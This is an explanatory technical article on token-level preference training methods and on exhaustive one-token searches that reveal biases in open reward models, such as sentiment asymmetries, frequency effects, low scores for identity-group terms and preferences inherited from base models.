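The DPO runs in the table used β = 0.1. In a test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1 kept the quality loss below 1%, but DPO then removed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO offers a better trade-off, though part of its advantage may come from training on several chosen tokens at once, while DPO uses one.

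The restraints in the loss matter as much as the data. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the limit on the chosen tokens' lead over the rejected token, 98% of the banned patterns disappeared, but the model's writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and it began to repeat single words. Without the penalty on the chosen and rejected logits, the score fell to 39.7. FTPO was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where the team had to restrict training to the final layer to avoid repetitive writing, and only 66% of the patterns disappeared.

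In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* applied the same loss to a different problem. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat one passage until they run out of space. The company's program, Antidoom, detects a passage of at least 60 characters that occurs at least four times, and rejects the token that begins the first repetition. The chosen tokens are up to 20 of the model's other likely options at that point. In one model, the most common first token was " the", which began 11% of loops, followed by " So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". These are useful words, so Antidoom uses fewer examples that reject the most common ones.

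Training on about 20,000 examples reduced the share of responses with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B when that model always chose the most likely token. Scores on other tests also rose. Liquid AI attributes these gains entirely to the reduction in loops, which is plausible because the models learn no mathematics or programming from the data. Comparing scores only on problems where the original model had not looped would test this explanation.

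The best results came from stopping early, when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in only about 35% of the training examples. Training longer tended to damage the model and often created new loops. High accuracy on single-token pairs is therefore a poor target by itself.

### Inferring token credit from whole responses

Most preference data has only one label per pair of responses, and many methods try to infer which tokens contributed to that label. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to give every token a reward so that the combined rewards reproduced the preferences between whole texts.

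Adding up token rewards can reintroduce a bias toward longer texts. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a text of 100 tokens worth 0.6 each scores 60, while a text of 50 tokens worth 0.9 each scores only 45. Averaging the rewards ranks the shorter text higher. In a 2025 update, Yang and colleagues described single tokens as too fine a unit and switched to rewarding short segments that are complete in meaning.

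Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley-Terry model at every position. They compare the first token of the chosen response with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, and so on to the end of the shorter response. If S is the value of a token after the text before it, then

P(chosen token preferred) = σ( S(chosen text so far, its next token) − S(rejected text so far, its next token) )

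When a chosen and a rejected response are compared position by position, the two tokens at each position usually follow different text, so they are not a true single-token pair. Suppose the chosen response is "Canberra is the capital" and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney". At the first position, the label ranks "Canberra" above "The", although "The" could begin an equally good answer. At the fourth, it ranks "capital" above "Sydney", but these were never alternatives, because one follows "Canberra is the" and the other follows "The capital is".

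The method corrects for the difference between the two responses' beginnings. Under the KL penalty, a token's value equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the text before it. In a true single-token pair, that text is the same for both tokens, so the term cancels. Here the beginnings differ, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the term separately, in one version with a small extra network. If the chosen response already had the better beginning, the correction gives its next token less of the credit.

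With Llama 3 8B, the two versions of the method averaged 70.4% and 70.5% on six standard tests, compared with 66.2% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, they averaged 61.0% and 60.7%, compared with 59.3%. LLM judges also preferred the method's answers, which were shorter than those of the other methods. These results show that the method trains better policies, but not whether it identified the tokens responsible for the preferences. The method also averages the loss over positions and ignores tokens past the end of the shorter response, and either change could account for some of the gain.

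When a wrong answer contains correct arithmetic, ordinary DPO penalises the arithmetic too. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) penalises a rejected token less if lowering its probability would also make the chosen response less likely. It identifies these tokens using the model's gradients, which describe how training on a piece of text would change the model's parameters.

The method scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO across 11 tests. Its formula keeps the weights of rejected tokens between 0.27 and 0.73, while tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1. The method therefore weakens the penalty on every rejected token, including the ones responsible for the error. Some of the improvement could come from this weaker penalty, and a comparison with a constant weight of 0.5 for rejected tokens would show how much.

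All of these methods start from the same single bit of information per pair. But pivotal token search gets new information by running the model from each point, and Wu and colleagues got it from their workers.

### What the label assumes about the rest of the response

The main objection to single-token labels is that a token's value depends on what follows it. Even " Canada" can be a correct continuation of "Paris, the capital of" if the sentence goes on to say that a quiz contestant gave this answer. A person who rejects the token assumes that the text will continue as usual.

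Pivotal token search defines a token's value as the success rate when a particular model writes the rest of the response. The scores from Nikulkov's method are similar, since they estimate the expected final reward at each point. In one of the Phi-4 pairs, the model has to solve an equation, and the chosen token begins "cross-multiplying" while the rejected one begins "multiplying both sides by". Both ways of solving the equation are valid. Cross-multiplying is better only because this model makes fewer mistakes with it, and another model might do equally well with either.

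The assumption also becomes less accurate as training changes the policy. Suppose the starting model succeeds 90% of the time after token A and 50% of the time after token B, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One version of Nguyen and colleagues' objective values each token by the starting model's average success. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55.

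Training on whole responses leads to a different policy. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every successful response by exp(1/0.1), about 22,000, before rescaling, whether the response begins with A or B. The odds of A against B therefore rise by a factor of only about 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the policy succeeds more than 99.9% of the time after either token. Token-level training teaches the policy to avoid B because the starting model often failed after it, while whole-response training keeps B as an option and corrects the tokens that follow.

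A real policy won't reach this ideal, and avoiding B may be easier to learn. Phi-4's higher scores in mathematics and science suggest that labels based on an imperfect continuation can still be useful. These labels should be most reliable when the policy stays close to the model that produced them, which is another reason for FTPO's restraints and for stopping early.

FTPO's own labels are checked less thoroughly. The chosen tokens are likely alternatives at the point where a loop or an overused phrase began, but Antidoom doesn't complete the response from each of them to see whether it ends well. Liquid AI found that suppressing one set of loops could cause other tokens to start new ones elsewhere. It therefore generates new responses from the trained model and repeats the process, so that the new labels reflect what that model generates.

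## What does scoring every one-token response show about a reward model?

The value of a token inside a longer response depends on what comes after it, but scoring a one-token response requires no assumption about how the text continues. There are also few enough one-token responses to score them all. Christian and colleagues did this for ten reward models, using a method called exhaustive token search.

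### How the search works

1. The team chose ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of January 2025. Nine came from the top 20 and had 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion. Five developers had built them, starting from Gemma 2 in four cases and from versions of Llama 3 in six.
2. They wrote a prompt that calls for a short answer and has clearly good and bad ones: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
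3. They gave each model every token in its vocabulary as the response, one at a time, and recorded the scores.
4. They sorted the tokens by score. The highest-scoring tokens are "optimal" and the lowest-scoring ones "pessimal".
5. To compare models with different vocabularies, they used only the tokens that the vocabularies share.

They then repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

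A reward model scores each token as a finished response, whereas a language model's probabilities measure how likely a response is to begin with that token. Several Gemma language models give "The" or "A" a high probability after this prompt because many answers begin that way, but neither word is an answer.

A complete search can also uncover preferences that nobody thought to test, unlike the rewriting experiments of Reber and colleagues, which measure the effect of an attribute chosen in advance, such as length or sentiment. But two tokens usually differ in several ways at once, so the search can't show which difference caused a gap between their scores.

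One token is the longest response for which a complete search is practical. The table assumes a computer that scores 1,000 responses per second.

| Response length | Responses, Llama 3 | Time | Responses, Gemma 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,000 | 2 minutes | 256,000 | 4 minutes |
| Two tokens | 16 billion | 190 days | 66 billion | 2 years |
| Three tokens | 2 quadrillion | 66,000 years | 17 quadrillion | 530,000 years |

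A hundred such computers could search all two-token responses for ten models and three prompts in about four months. That would be expensive but possible, while searching all three-token responses is infeasible.

### How much the models disagree

The team compared the models' rankings with Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of items and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order (C) and how many they put in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

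τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one model ranks four tokens as "love", "hope", "freedom", "murder", and another ranks them as "freedom", "love", "hope", "murder". The models disagree on the order of "freedom" and "love" and of "freedom" and "hope", but agree on the other four pairs, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

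The share of pairs on which two rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2, or 67% in this example, so τ is easy to compare with pairwise accuracy. The conversion is only approximate for real reward models because they often give two tokens the same score. For instance, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored "Love" at 4.281 both with and without a leading space.

For the "greatest thing" prompt, τ was positive for every pair of models but varied widely. Models that shared a developer, a base model or a similar size tended to rank tokens more alike. All ten had done well on the same leaderboard, so a high position there does not make two reward models interchangeable.

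The scores also differ in scale. Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the shared tokens an average score of −30.4, and the next version gave them −9.3. These averages don't affect τ, and they mean nothing by themselves because a reward model's scores have no absolute zero. The spread of the scores does matter, and their standard deviation fell from about 3.5 to 1.0. If the same ratio held for ordinary responses, a developer who switched versions without changing β would make the KL penalty more than three times as strong relative to the reward.

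### Finer distinctions among good answers

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In the small Gemma model, shared tokens scored an average of −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The top token, "LOVE", scored 4.6, which is seven standard deviations above the average, while the lowest tokens were only about three below the average.

Any sensible judge would produce a similar pattern. Most of the vocabulary is code fragments, parts of words and other text that is useless as an answer, so a judge has little reason to score one of these tokens above another.

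Christian and colleagues used AFINN-111, a word list that rates sentiment from −5 to 5, and fitted one line to the models' scores for the positive words and another to their scores for the negative words. The line for positive words was steeper on average (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05) and in eight of the ten models. These models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When the prompt said "best" instead of "greatest", nine models showed this pattern.

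This pattern could still reflect good judgment. When the prompt asks for the best thing ever, "joy" is a better answer than "okay", but "delay" and "murder" are both wrong, and it hardly matters which is worse. If the models are responding to the question, the pattern should reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing ever.

On average, the ten models showed a full reversal: negative words scored higher than positive ones and had a steeper line. But only five of the models showed the steeper slope individually, so there is little sign of a full reversal in the other five.

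The team compares this with an effect in human choices. People choosing between two holidays tend to pick the one with more good features, even if it also has more bad ones. When they have to cancel one of the two, they tend to cancel that same holiday. The team suggests that asking labelers only which response is better could make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. That would be a problem for a model meant to discourage harmful responses.

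The search gives little support for this suggestion, because all ten models learned from existing preference data and nobody varied the question that labelers were asked. A label that names the better of two responses also identifies the worse one. The wording could still change which features labelers notice, but testing that would require labels for the same pairs under both questions. Failing to distinguish well among bad responses may also matter less than it seems, since in simulations by Shang and colleagues, errors about responses that scored below the policy's current average were usually harmless.

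### Answers that suit both questions

Many tokens scored low on both the "best" and the "worst" prompt. A few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as full as one's own. "Best" and "worst" were therefore not simple opposites for the reward model.

The team separated these patterns by adding and subtracting each token's two scores. The sum is high for tokens that suit both questions and low for tokens that suit neither. The difference is high for "love", which fits only the positive question, and low for "despair", which fits only the negative one. Suppose "love" scores 4 on "best" and −4 on "worst", "depends" scores 2 on both, and a fragment of code scores −8 on both. The sums are 0, 4 and −16. The differences are 8, 0 and 0, so the difference alone doesn't distinguish "depends" from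 the code.

"Depends" is a reasonable reply to a question about the best thing ever, but in training a policy could learn to give the same evasive reply to questions that have a definite answer. The search can't show whether this happens, because both of its questions ask for opinions.

The highest scores were generally lower for "worst" prompts than for "best" prompts. This is no evidence that the models penalize negative answers, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts.

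### Higher scores for common words

The team also tested whether the models favour common words. They measured how a word's score related to the logarithm of its frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. Positive words are more common than negative ones in English, so the team repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words (p < 0.05).

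| Prompt | Without controlling for sentiment | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment removes much of the evidence of a preference for common words on the two positive prompts, but strengthens it on the "worst" prompt. Positive words are common but are bad answers to that question, so sentiment partly hides any such preference.

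The number of significant results differs between the "greatest" and "best" prompts, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing here and each model's scores for the two prompts were closely correlated. The effect may be close to the limit of what this analysis can detect. The controlled analysis can include only words with a sentiment rating, and having fewer words makes a real effect harder to find. The ten results are also not independent, since some of the models share a base model or developer.

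The preference might also be partly justified, because rare words include technical terms and obscure names, which are poor answers to a general question whatever their sentiment. Controlling for how specific or abstract a word is would help separate these explanations.

The team calls the result a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like familiar things, and suggests that it may contribute to the generic style of chatbots. A KL penalty already favours words that are likely under the starting model, so a reward for common words would count their frequency twice. But the team did not train a policy, and a preference among one-word answers may not apply to word choice in a paragraph. The effect may come from the language model from which each reward model started.

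### Low scores for identity groups

Some of the lowest-scoring tokens were names for groups of people. The small Gemma model scored "blacks" at −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer also gave very low scores to terms for minority groups. Christian and colleagues mention "homosexuals" as another example.

They suspect this is a side effect of training reward models to avoid harm. Names for minority groups may appear more often in unsafe, rejected responses than in chosen ones, so a model could learn to penalise the names themselves. Researchers have seen this in hate-speech detectors, which flag harmless sentences because they contain a word such as "Muslim". The developers published too little about their training data for the team to test this explanation.

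A low score for "blacks" as the greatest thing ever would not by itself show bias, because the name of any group of people is an odd answer and this noun is often offensive. "Pathologist" also scored −9.25, presumably not because of prejudice against pathologists. A fair test would compare the names of many groups in the same grammatical form.

Two other results make the concern more serious. In a search for short token sequences, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring responses to both the positive and the negative prompts. If the model only rated the group negatively, it should have scored the word higher as an answer to "worst", so it seems to penalise any mention of the group. In a separate comparison, described below, the ten models also ranked identity groups and sexual terms much lower than people did.

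A bare noun lacks the context that would show whether its use is respectful, so we can't use these scores to predict how a model will score a full response containing the same word. Kumar and colleagues found that adding "I am black." to the start of a response *raised* its score in a reward model trained on Reddit comments. The two findings don't conflict, because the models, data and wording were all different, but they show that generalising from a single word is risky.

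### Comparing the models with people

To check whether the rankings match human judgments, the team used EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items from Wikipedia, each with a picture, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" The items include people, objects and concepts. Volunteers can skip a pair or ask for more information.

The data cover 12,515 users, 7,530 items and 1,805,124 votes. (The paper also gives the number of items as 7,350, but it reports an average of 479.4 comparisons per item. Each vote involves two items, so 3,610,248 appearances divided by 479.4 gives about 7,530.)

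With 7,530 items there are more than 28 million possible pairs, so the votes cover at most 6% of them. The website estimates the rest with Elo ratings, a system from chess that works much like the Bradley-Terry model. An item gains points when it wins a vote, and more points for beating a highly rated opponent. The ratings are more reliable for some items than others because the number of comparisons per item has a standard deviation of 464, nearly as large as the average.

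The team gave each reward model a new prompt asking for a "single thing, person, or concept" and scored the items' names as responses. The average τ between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two models. If we ignore ties, this means a typical model agreed with the human ranking on about 65% of pairs of items, while two models agreed with each other on about 78%. Models and people agreed more closely about the top 100 items than about the bottom 100.

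The models have something in common that the human ranking lacks. It could be a bias, but some of it probably comes from the test itself:

- **The question is different.** "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't say what the ranking is for. One visitor might choose the more important item, and another the one they like more.
- **People saw pictures.** An attractive photograph could win votes, and the reward models saw only names.
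- **The users are volunteers.** They may not represent the wider population, or the labelers whose preferences trained the models. They also have no particular reason to answer carefully.
- **The models are related.** Several share a developer or base model, which raises their agreement with one another.

The size of these effects is unknown, but it could be estimated by asking a second group of people the question that the reward models received, without pictures, and comparing their ranking with EloEverything's. If the two human rankings also had a τ of about 0.3, the models would disagree with people no more than two groups of people disagree with each other when asked in different ways.

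A preference for short or long responses could also affect the models' rankings in this comparison, because the items' names vary in length, averaging about two words. One-token responses avoid this problem, but the comparison tests the models on recognisable names instead of fragments of words and code.

### Are one-token answers too unusual?

The main objection to exhaustive token search is that developers train reward models on full responses, and a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A single token may be so unlike a full response that its score is weak evidence of how the model scores ordinary answers.

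The objection is strongest for the rankings of code fragments, parts of words and control tokens, which no policy would give as an answer. It is weaker for words like "love" or "freedom", since the prompt asks for one word and a good chatbot would give one. The results on sentiment and word frequency use only real words, so they don't depend on the fragments and control tokens.

Some indirect evidence links the token rankings to performance on longer responses. The closer two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, which uses ordinary responses, the more similar their token rankings were. In a regression, leaderboard closeness and a shared base model together explained 80% of the variation in similarity, with nearly all the weight on leaderboard closeness. But models with neighbouring ranks often came from the same family: the three 27-billion-parameter Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and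 5th, and the three Llama 3.1 models ranked 10th to 12th. With only ten models, it is therefore hard to tell whether similar token rankings reflect similar performance or a shared base model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from 3 prompts to 54 and found consistent results, so the patterns probably don't come from one peculiar wording. The responses were still single words, so the results don't answer the objection about length.

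The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 study's search for longer responses. A program started with placeholder text and repeatedly replaced tokens to raise or lower the score, keeping the number of tokens fixed. Unlike exhaustive search, this method isn't guaranteed to find the highest- or lowest-scoring response.

Several patterns reappeared. The highest-scoring answers to the positive questions featured love and life, and sequences of programming terms scored low on both "best" and "worst". Longer answers that called the question subjective scored high on both, as "depends" had. They did especially well on "worst", which the 2026 paper suggests may reflect a general avoidance of negative language, even where such language is appropriate. The paper describes these results as "preliminary evidence" that findings about single tokens extend to longer responses.

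The evidence is limited because the search used only the smallest of the ten models, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test the effect of framing or the agreement with people on longer responses. Many of the responses the search found were also ungrammatical strings of words, symbols and emoji, which are longer than one token but probably even less like the training data than the word "love".

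One result from this search also shows that a one-token test can miss large effects of formatting. As a single token, "LOVE" scored 4.6 on the "greatest thing" prompt. With two asterisks on each side, which chatbots use to mark bold type, it scored 9.0. The asterisks can't fit into the same token as the word and don't change its meaning, but by the Bradley-Terry formula the model would prefer the bold version about 99% of the time. The gap of 4.5 points is more than six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle", another good answer.

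A better test would place the same words in ordinary answers. An experimenter could write a short answer around each of several hundred nouns, such as "I'd say love, because it gives people a reason to care for one another." The same model would score both the nouns alone and the full answers, and τ would measure how well the two rankings agree. The reasons would have to be equally convincing for every noun, which is difficult, so the experimenter could also use a fixed sentence with no reason, such as "The greatest thing ever is love." A high τ for the fixed sentence but a low one for the full answers would mean that the model's one-word preferences carry over to a full sentence but have little influence once an answer contains an argument.

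## Do one-token preferences come from the preference data or from the pretrained model?

A reward model should reflect the preferences in its training data, but it starts as a copy of a language model that already gives some words higher probability than others. Results from two small reward models by the same developer suggest that this starting point affects the scores. When Christian and colleagues ran their 2025 token search with the "greatest thing ever" question, the model built on Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest, although both had trained on the same preference data.

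The two models differ less than their top words suggest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE" at 3.25, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives "freedom" only a 53% chance of being preferred to "LOVE". In the Gemma-based model, "freedom" is not among the top 20 tokens, and "LOVE" has at least a two-thirds chance of being preferred to it.

Across all ten reward models in that study, the base model by itself explained about 27% of the variance in how similarly two models ranked tokens. But with controls for developer, size and leaderboard rank, the evidence for a separate effect of the base model was weak (p < 0.10).

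### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues compared two lists of words instead of two single words. Psychologists divide many human concerns into agency, which covers achieving one's own goals, and communion, which covers forming and keeping relationships. An existing dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "friends" and "family" for communion. Some entries are only stems, which the team completed by hand because an automatic search for words beginning with "win" would also have found "winter".

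The test had four steps:

1. The team wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They combined three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word.
2. The ten reward models from the 2025 study scored the words as answers, which gave 263 rankings per model and prompt.
3. For each model and prompt, the team took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.
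4. They compared the four models built on Gemma with the six built on Llama.

On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43, which is usually considered medium. If both groups are normally distributed, a random result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

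Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. These averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The team ran the same test with a dictionary of five moral concerns. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than like a difference in values.

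The 54 prompts are close paraphrases, so they add little independent evidence, and the comparison still depends on ten reward models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Some of the words are also longer than one token. When the team reanalyzed the 2025 scores using only single-token words, it found the same pattern, but had too few prompts for a statistical test.

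### The same difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as the next token after each prompt. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

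The versions that had only been pretrained also showed the pattern, so the difference existed before any training on human preferences. Results from the instruction-tuned models alone would not show this, because such models have usually had some preference training and the pattern could have come from Google's and Meta's preference data.

### Reading two language models as a reward

The team also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for differences between the two language models. It used the implicit reward from DPO, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, then

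implicit reward = β(log q − log p) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Training Gemma on this reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody has trained it that way, so the reward describes how the two models differ, and neither model learned it from people.

Rare tokens distort this measure because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If Llama gives a code fragment a chance of one in 100 million and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, the ratio is 10,000, although neither model will ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

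weighted score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | log q − log p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 10% | 40% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 50% | 20% | −0.92 | −0.32 |
| Code fragment | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The average probability of "Freedom" is 25%, so its weighted score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. The weighting reduces the code fragment's score to almost zero, when it would otherwise rank far above "Freedom".

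To test the measure, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They tried eight formulas for comparing this copy with the original. Four of them, including the weighted score, put all ten words in the top ten when the test used the same chat format as the training. In a different format, the weighted score tied for best with a version that weights only by the second model's probability. The team chose the weighted score because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking. The test was easy because the fine-tuned copy answered every test prompt with one of the ten words.

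On the real models, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest score, −0.51, went to the asterisks that begin bold type, so the largest negative difference was in formatting.

Many of the other high-scoring tokens, such as "Un", "Har" and "Lib", are the beginnings of longer answers. Llama also favoured "Friend", which may be the start of the communion word "Friendship", so this search doesn't always show which kind of answer a token begins.

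When the comparison was repeated for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap usually grew with model size. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models differ more in their values, because a model that is more certain of its first choice can also produce scores further from zero. For example, if Llama gives "Love" a probability of 20% and Gemma's probability rises from 50% to 99%, the weighted score goes from −0.32 to −0.95, even though "Love" was Gemma's favourite answer throughout.

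Log-probabilities also have a drawback as a substitute for a reward model. According to *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reward models that compute their scores from log-probabilities generalise worse than those with a separate output layer, even with the same data, loss and language model.

### Training on identical preferences

Existing reward models differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. They trained one model from each on about 77,000 Skywork preferences, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score every token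 in its vocabulary.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next three as the models moved towards each other, and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

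The final gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models depended little on which dataset they were trained on, but it shrank as the amount of data increased. At about 100,000 pairs, most of the gap had disappeared. Many public datasets are smaller than that.

In a further experiment, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other models did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened, and it remained after training on 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs.

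The pattern is less clear in the top tokens than in the word lists. The table shows the highest-scoring tokens in the Skywork runs, leaving out repeats that differ only in spacing or capitalization.

| Base model | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | sonder, Starlight, Stardust | Wonder, sonder, Possibility |
| Llama 3.2 3B | imagination, curiosity, Unlimited, satisfying | groot, LOVE, .SUCCESS, LIFE, imagination |
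| Qwen2.5 3B | Instruction, Giving, Learning, Information, Understanding | ERCHANTABILITY, Create, Learning, help, Creators |

"Freedom" is missing from the Llama-based model's list, and "LOVE" is second. The Gemma-based model's list doesn't include "love". Qwen's top token is a piece of "merchantability", a word common in software licences. The difference between the word lists persisted in these runs, but the contrast between "love" and "freedom" that prompted the research did not reappear at the top of the lists.

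The original two models still differed strongly on agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, far more than Christian and colleagues used in their own runs. The training method may be one reason. The models' developer used GRM, which keeps the base model's ability to generate text while it learns to score responses, and this could also preserve more of the base model's preferences. Christian and colleagues note that isolating the method's effect would take further experiments.

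### What the training runs leave open

The models with more data also trained for longer. With two passes through the data and 16 pairs per step, 13,000 pairs take about 1,600 steps and 106,000 pairs take about 13,000 steps. The extra steps, rather than the extra preferences, could therefore explain the smaller gap. The Skywork runs are evidence against this, since their gap stopped shrinking well before training ended.

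The team also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training every parameter might remove more of the base model's influence. The first checkpoint came after 16,000 pairs, so the experiment does not show how large the gap was before that.

A difference between two training runs can also be partly chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and the same frozen copy of Gemma 2B, so that only the output layers could differ. The variance of the ten scores for the same response was above 4 on average. Some of this variance doesn't affect how a model ranks responses, because the scores have no fixed zero. But a comparison of base models needs several runs of each to show that the families differ more than repeated runs do. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole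 Llama–Gemma difference, because the difference has the same direction across datasets and model sizes.

### Does the base model matter for longer responses?

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from different starting points on the same mixture of Skywork and Tulu preferences. (Tulu is a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training Llama.) The table shows the best RewardBench 2 result for each starting point.

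| Starting model | Average | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The first four models all come from the same pretrained Llama, but their average accuracy differs by almost 8 points. Reward models therefore inherit properties from instruction tuning as well as from pretraining. This difference doesn't show that the models have different values, because some may be more capable than others.

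In a more direct test of preferences, the team had eight language models answer 977 prompts and had the reward models rank the answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held for reward models trained on either Tulu or Skywork data.

Fein and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 4,800 responses from 24 language models. For each response, they measured how much more probability one language model assigned it than a panel of others did, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They were positive for some models and negative for others, so a reward model can penalise a familiar style as well as reward it. Both studies suggest that the base model affects the scores of ordinary responses, but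 neither tested whether a preference for a word like "freedom" carries over to a full answer.

### Policies inherit preferences too

Like the preference for common words, preferences inherited from the pretrained model can count twice in RLHF, once through the reward model and once through the KL penalty. The Llama-based reward model in the opening example scored "freedom" 0.11 points above "LOVE". With β = 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of "freedom" over "LOVE" by about 3. If the policy also started from Llama, it might already favour "freedom", and the KL penalty would help preserve that preference.

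Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the base model still affects a policy after training. They asked models what a speaker would say about something like a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback or HH, using DPO or PPO. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the differences between Qwen and Llama remained throughout.

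The preference data also had a visible effect. UltraFeedback pushed both models towards being informative, and HH pushed them towards being kind. The PPO runs probably understate this effect because they all used the same reward model, which had been trained on parts of both datasets.

Post-training can also change a single model's values considerably. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through each stage of training with 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. The base model could still have a lasting effect, since the same data can move two models far in the same direction without closing the gap between them.

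### Separating the two sources in a test

A one-token score depends on both the preference data and the base model's existing tendencies. Few training pairs compare one-word answers such as "love" and "freedom", so training may change their scores only indirectly, through what the model learns from other pairs. The base model's internal representation of the words then has a large influence on the scores.

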